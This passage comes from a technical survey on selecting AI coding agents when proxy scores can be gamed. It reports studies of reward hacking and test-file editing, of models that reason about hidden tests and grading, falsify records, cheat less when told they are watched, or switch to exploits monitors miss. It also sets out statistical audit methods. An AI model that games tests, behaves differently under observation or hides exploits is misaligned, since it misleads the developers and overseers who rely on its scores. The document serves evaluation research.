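| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint believed that graders wanted honesty, it would look more honest than the early one. A developer who used only the promise test to choose between them could therefore pick the checkpoint whose honesty depends more on being graded.

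The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack by editing test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one habit rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to adopt hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

Based on these figures, the method seems suited only to comparisons within one model family. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 has a smaller gap than the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest gap could end up with a hacker. Part of the reason may be that the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids this problem, but each measurement takes at least two extra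 training runs, and the study used 36 for every o3 checkpoint. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not absorbed the beliefs.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that hacks without seeking reward because it has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will score it. A reward-seeker whose grader rewards only good work may never hack. Agent B could therefore have a gap near zero and agent A a large one, even though A is the better choice under present conditions. The gap is more useful for judging how a candidate might change when the grading changes or stops.

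### Models that recognise tests

A test for reward hacking is informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in deployment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a checkpoint of o3 that, when given an impossible coding task, reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

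Later training can make it harder to tell why a model behaves well. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now acted well for good reasons or had stopped stating its reasoning about oversight.

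In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how telling a model that it is being tested affects cheating. In one task with a planted shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was quick work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other planted shortcuts, and did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had an accidental flaw.

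Suppose agent B cheats on 30% of ordinary tasks but on only 5% of those it recognises as tests for cheating, while D cannot tell such tests from ordinary tasks. B would then look more honest than D. If the developer subtracted each agent's measured cheating rate from its proxy score, B would get 0.81, A 0.80 and D 0.72, and the developer would deploy B.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's reading of the model's internal states, awareness of being tested shaped some choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice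 did, would estimate the effect directly.

Telling an agent that it is being watched can also reduce cheating. When Ghosh told Sonnet 5.5 that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, the number of cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 8. The sentence "This session is recorded" reduced it to 6, and an instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced it to 1. Success on the solvable versions of the tasks did not measurably change. The lower rate is the relevant one if the developer will monitor the agent in deployment and tell it so. If the warning appears only during testing, the test will underestimate how often the agent cheats in deployment.

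### Choosing by the test suite

A pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the same tests were used to choose the candidate. One critic of Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 argued that if a company runs the same evaluations on many checkpoints, adjusts the training, and releases a checkpoint once it passes enough of them, the released model is guaranteed to pass. That model might be well behaved, but it might also have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or be deceptive enough to recognise the tests.

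Members of the team behind the assessment replied that this did not describe their process well. They had relied mostly on searching for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, which is harder to satisfy than a fixed list of tests. They had chosen not to train on examples resembling their blackmail test, because that would have been too narrow a fix. They gave less weight to evaluations that had guided training. They had also tested early snapshots of the model, where they would have expected a deceptive model to slip up at some point. They conceded that searching for new inputs has the same problem, since a developer can keep adjusting a model until the search finds nothing. They had not reserved any evaluation for the end.

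The objection is strongest when test results feed back into training. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 10 are honest, 80 hack in ways the tests detect, and 10 hack only in ways the tests miss. If the developer discards every candidate that fails, 20 remain, and half are honest. Suppose the developer instead retrains the 80 that failed until they pass, and a quarter of them become honest while the rest switch to exploits the tests miss. All 100 then pass, but only 30 are honest. The puzzle-solving model that swapped one kind of cheating for another under a monitor shows that this kind of switch can happen.

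Even without retraining, large pools still have the earlier problem when the tests miss some hackers. If each hacker has a 10% chance of using an exploit that the hidden tests miss completely, a pool with 20 hackers has an 88% chance of containing at least one undetected hacker.

A developer can limit both effects by reserving some tests for a single check of the chosen candidate. In the retraining example, a reserved set that caught half of the remaining hackers would raise the share of honest candidates among those that passed from 30% to 46%. The reserved tests should contain different kinds of temptation from the earlier tests, because new examples of a familiar kind will miss the same exploits that the earlier tests missed. If the chosen candidate fails and the developer returns to training, the next candidate needs a fresh set, because the result has begun to guide the process.

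## Spending a small budget of true measurements

Expert judgements measure the true value directly, so judging even a few dozen tasks can correct errors in a ranking based on proxy scores. The developer has to decide how many judgements to collect, which runs the experts should judge, and how to combine their judgements with the proxy scores.

### How many tasks to judge

Suppose experts judge n randomly chosen tasks from each of the four coding agents and always recognise an exploit. The measured gap between two agents with true values v₁ and v₂ has a standard error of

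√[(v₁(1 − v₁) + v₂(1 − v₂)) / n]

A leads B by 0.24, which equals two standard errors when each agent is measured on about 29 tasks. A leads D by only 0.08, so reaching two standard errors takes about 226 tasks per agent.

With these numbers, A gets the higher score about 98% of the time. But the measured gap will reach two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many tasks. RAVEL, the procedure from *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, needed far more because its guarantee allows for the worst possible noise and holds no matter how often the developer checks the results.

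Finding out whether an agent cheats at all takes fewer reviews. In this example, a change that fails the tests is never a genuine repair, so experts need to review only the changes that pass. Exploits make up 35% of B's passes and 12% of D's. Reviewing seven of B's passes gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit. The same chance for D takes 24 reviews.

However, one exploit is not enough to reject an agent. If the pool contained only C and D, the developer should choose D, which cheats but repairs more faults than C. Twenty-four clean passes also don't prove that A never cheats, since they are compatible with exploits in up to about 12% of its passes.

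### Prediction-powered inference

The developer can save reviews by using the proxy scores as well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For the average outcome, their estimate is

average proxy score over N unjudged runs + average of (true outcome − proxy score) over n judged runs

The second term estimates the proxy's bias and removes it. A 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

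1.96 √(variance of (true outcome − proxy score) / n + variance of the proxy score / N)

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the proxy is, as long as the judged and unjudged runs come from the same distribution of tasks. The table gives the margins for 50 judged tasks and 10,000 unjudged ones.

| Agent | Judged outcomes alone | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|
| A | ±0.111 | ±0.008 |
| B | ±0.138 | ±0.127 |
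| C | ±0.139 | ±0.010 |
| D | ±0.124 | ±0.083 |

The method helps most with the honest agents, whose proxy scores need no correction, and least with B. A very small margin can also be misleading, because the developer estimates the variance of the correction from the judged runs, and if none of those runs includes an exploit, the estimated variance is zero. With 20 judged tasks, this would happen to D 12% of the time, and D would then appear as honest as A.

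A poor proxy can even make the estimate noisier than the judged outcomes alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a weight λ:

average true outcome on judged runs + λ × (average proxy on unjudged runs − average proxy on judged runs)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the proxy, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The data determine the best value in between. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbot answers. If people preferred each side half the time and the model's errors were symmetric, λ = 1 would require 27% more human labels than ignoring the model for the same precision. The best λ, about 0.37, would require 13% fewer.

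The savings are larger for the coding agents. The next table shows how many judged tasks per agent it takes for the gap to equal two standard errors, assuming enough unjudged runs that their noise is negligible.

| Method | A from B | A from D |
|---|---|---|
| Judged outcomes alone | 29 | 226 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 15 | 57 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 14 | 55 |
| Judging only runs that passed | 12 | 45 |

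In the last row, the estimate is the agent's pass rate multiplied by the share of reviewed passes that were genuine.

### Each candidate needs its own correction

Estimating one correction for the whole pool saves money but does not change the ranking, because every score shifts equally. Across the four coding agents, the average correction is −0.10. Applying it to all of them gives B 0.76, D 0.72, A 0.70 and C 0.40, the same order as before.

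*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. In its setting, a company chooses among versions of a service using cheap scores from a language model and occasional human audits. If the scores' bias can differ between versions, then for any method that never audits, there are two possible worlds with identical scores but different best versions. The method chooses wrongly at least half the time in at least one of them.

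A shared correction can also do harm. A common approach estimates a judge's sensitivity (the share of good work it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad work it rejects), then computes

corrected score = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If the visible tests are the judge, they accept every genuine repair in B's work but reject only 32% of the bad changes, so J is 0.32. Applying B's rates to every agent gives B its true value of 0.56 but lowers A to 0.37. B's false lead grows from 0.06 to 0.19 because the formula divides it by J.

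Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect when comparing two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
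| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with a separate correction for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only the separate corrections put the right model first, and even they overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before sharing a correction, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied.

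### Which runs to judge

Reviewing suspicious or high-scoring work is sensible, but the developer must account for how the reviewed runs were chosen. Suppose experts review every change that passes the tests and a random 10% of those that fail. A plain average of their verdicts gives A 0.98, C 0.91, D 0.86 and B 0.64. C ranks above D, although C's true value is much lower, because the average leaves out most of C's many failures.

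Ao and colleagues correct for this with the reweighting used in importance sampling. If a run had probability π of being audited, the estimate is

average proxy score + average of [(true outcome − proxy score) / π for audited runs, 0 for the others]

This gives the right value on average for every agent, as long as the developer records π and never sets it to zero. For a fixed number of audits, the best π is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error, given what the developer can see about the run. For the coding agents, most audits should go to runs that pass the tests. A small share should still go to failures, because a real developer does not know in advance that the tests never reject a genuine repair.

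Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, also decides which candidates to run:

1. Calculate a corrected estimate and a confidence interval for each candidate.
2. Take the candidate with the highest estimate and the rival whose interval reaches highest.
3. Run both on new cases, and decide at random, with probability π, whether to audit each result.
4. Stop when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others.

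Ordinary confidence intervals would be unreliable because a developer who checks after every audit has many chances to stop on a lucky result. PP-LUCB uses wider intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks. In a test on classifying customer support tickets, reported in the March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues found the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by 90%. In synthetic tests, concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable cost about half as much as auditing at a uniform rate.

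*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles a related problem, in which people compare pairs of models and their earlier answers determine which pair they see next.

A similar approach would save many reviews on the coding agents. C's true value cannot exceed its pass rate of 0.50, so the developer can drop C once reviews show that another agent's true value is clearly higher. Reviewing 12 passes from B and 45 each from A and D then makes both gaps equal to two standard errors. This takes 102 reviews, compared with 904 if experts judged 226 random tasks from each agent.

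The November version of the paper adds another way to reduce the number of human answers needed. One answer can sometimes score every candidate that handled the same case. For example, an expert who records the correct category of a support ticket has scored every model that classified it. Reviewing A's repair does not show whether B's repair works, but an expert can check both by writing a sound hidden test for the fault.

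### Active offline policy selection

With hundreds of candidates, even a few runs each may be too many. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start from offline estimates and use each live run to learn about several policies at once. Their model, a Gaussian process, treats the unknown values of all the policies as jointly normal, with

covariance of two policies' values = σ² exp(−distance / ℓ)

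The distance is the average difference between the two policies' actions in situations from the log, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Each offline estimate counts as one noisy measurement of a policy's value, and each live run as another. The next policy to run is the one with the highest

estimated value + √(β × variance of the estimate)

so a policy can earn a trial by looking good or by being uncertain. After each run, the model updates every estimate. When the budget is spent, the developer deploys the policy with the highest estimated value.

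The tests covered nine simulated control tasks with 50 policies each, and four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. The offline estimates came from fitted Q evaluation. The method soon had lower regret than either choosing by those estimates or spreading live runs evenly. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret was less than half that of the offline choice within 100 runs. Poor offline estimates made the method perform worse, and Konyushkova and colleagues found that ignoring the worst estimates could work better.

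*Active Offline Policy Selection* also tests the method on a real robot that stacks objects. One test used results from 36 policies to predict which of 69 checkpoints of the best policy would do well. When run, the five most promising checkpoints all beat the existing best by 1.55% to 4.95%.

**Rare exploits.** The covariance formula assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values. If distance is the share of tasks on which two coding agents act differently, A is 0.10 from D, 0.30 from B and 1 from C. With ℓ = 1, the formula gives correlations of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.37 between A's value and the values of D, B and C. But B is almost as far below A in value as C is, even though it acts like A on 70% of tasks. A successful run by A therefore raises the estimate of B's value too much.

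The problem gets worse as exploits become rarer and more harmful. An agent that behaves like A on 99% of tasks and destroys a customer's data on the rest would have a correlation of 0.99 with A. If the harmful action occurs only in situations missing from the log, the distance between the two agents is zero. The model then gives both agents the same estimate, however many judged runs the developer adds.

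The offline estimates may also have proxy bias, which the model treats as noise. Suppose the developer gives each offline estimate as much weight as 25 judged runs, and ignore the correlations between agents. B's estimate starts at 0.86 and A's at 0.80. After seven judged runs of each agent, B's and D's combined estimates fall below A's on average. The rule for choosing the next run helps correct overestimates because it tries overrated agents early. It may take much longer to try an honest agent that the offline estimates underrate.

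In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) use live runs both to evaluate the candidates and to train them further. They consider offline estimates mostly too unreliable to decide deployment and use them only to order the candidates' first trials. After each round of training, their method forecasts the candidate's future scores by simulation, based on its recent scores. It then trains the candidate whose simulated scores have the highest 95th percentile. They report consistent improvements over existing methods on simulated walking robots. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method but forecasts by extending a straight line through the latest scores.

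If the live score were the share of visible tests passed, this extra training could favour agents that were learning to exploit the tests.

### Shortlists for a live trial

Companies often use a simpler plan. They rank the candidates offline, run the top k in an A/B test, and deploy the winner. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that the usual measures ignore the harm that poor candidates do during the trial. They adapt a measure from finance:

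SharpeRatio@k = (value of the best shortlisted policy − value of the logging policy) / standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' values

In one example, two estimators have the same average error, rank correlation and regret. One underrates good policies, while the other overrates bad ones and so puts worse policies into the trial. Only SharpeRatio@k distinguishes them. In experiments on seven control tasks, SharpeRatio@5 and rank correlation disagreed about the best estimator in 36 of 70 trials.

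The ratio also has a weakness, because the standard deviation penalises variety as well as harm. With a logging policy worth 0.645, as in the coding example, a shortlist of A and D scores 3.9, while a shortlist of two mediocre agents worth 0.70 and 0.71 would score 13.

For the coding agents, the benefit of a trial depends on what it records. The table assumes that the offline estimates match the pass rates and that the trial is large enough to remove noise.

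| Shortlist | Ratio using pass rates | Ratio using true values | Winner by pass rate | Winner by expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | 10.3 | 0.9 | B | D |
| B, D, A | 8.2 | 1.6 | B | A |

A trial that records passed tests can correct errors in the offline estimates, but it leaves B in first place and exposes users to B's exploits during the trial. Having experts judge a shortlist of two candidates reduces the regret from 0.24 to 0.08, and a shortlist of three reduces it to zero. The shortlist of two misses A because reward hackers take both places. A developer who suspects hacking should therefore make the shortlist longer than noise in the offline estimates alone would require, or reserve a place for a trusted agent.

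### When experts miss exploits

All these calculations assume the experts recognise every exploit. A ranks first only if they recognise more than one fifth of the exploits, as with judge models and hidden tests.

| Exploits that experts recognise | Judged tasks to separate A from B | Judged tasks to separate A from D | Reviewed passes for a 95% chance of catching B | Reviewed passes for a 95% chance of catching D |
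|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 226 | 7 | 24 |
| Half | 181 | about 1,500 | 16 | 48 |
| One fifth | Impossible | Impossible | 42 | 122 |
| None | B ranks first | B ranks first | Impossible | Impossible |

If the experts miss half the exploits, the audit becomes more than six times as expensive. If they recognise none, further reviews make the developer more confident in the wrong agent. Prediction-powered inference doesn't protect against this, because it corrects the proxy towards the experts' verdicts even when those verdicts are wrong.

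The developer can estimate how many exploits the experts recognise by hiding known ones among the changes they review. If the experts catch 15 of 20, their recognition rate for that kind of exploit is probably well above one fifth. The estimate does not apply to exploits that people do not yet know about, and a newly trained agent may have found one.
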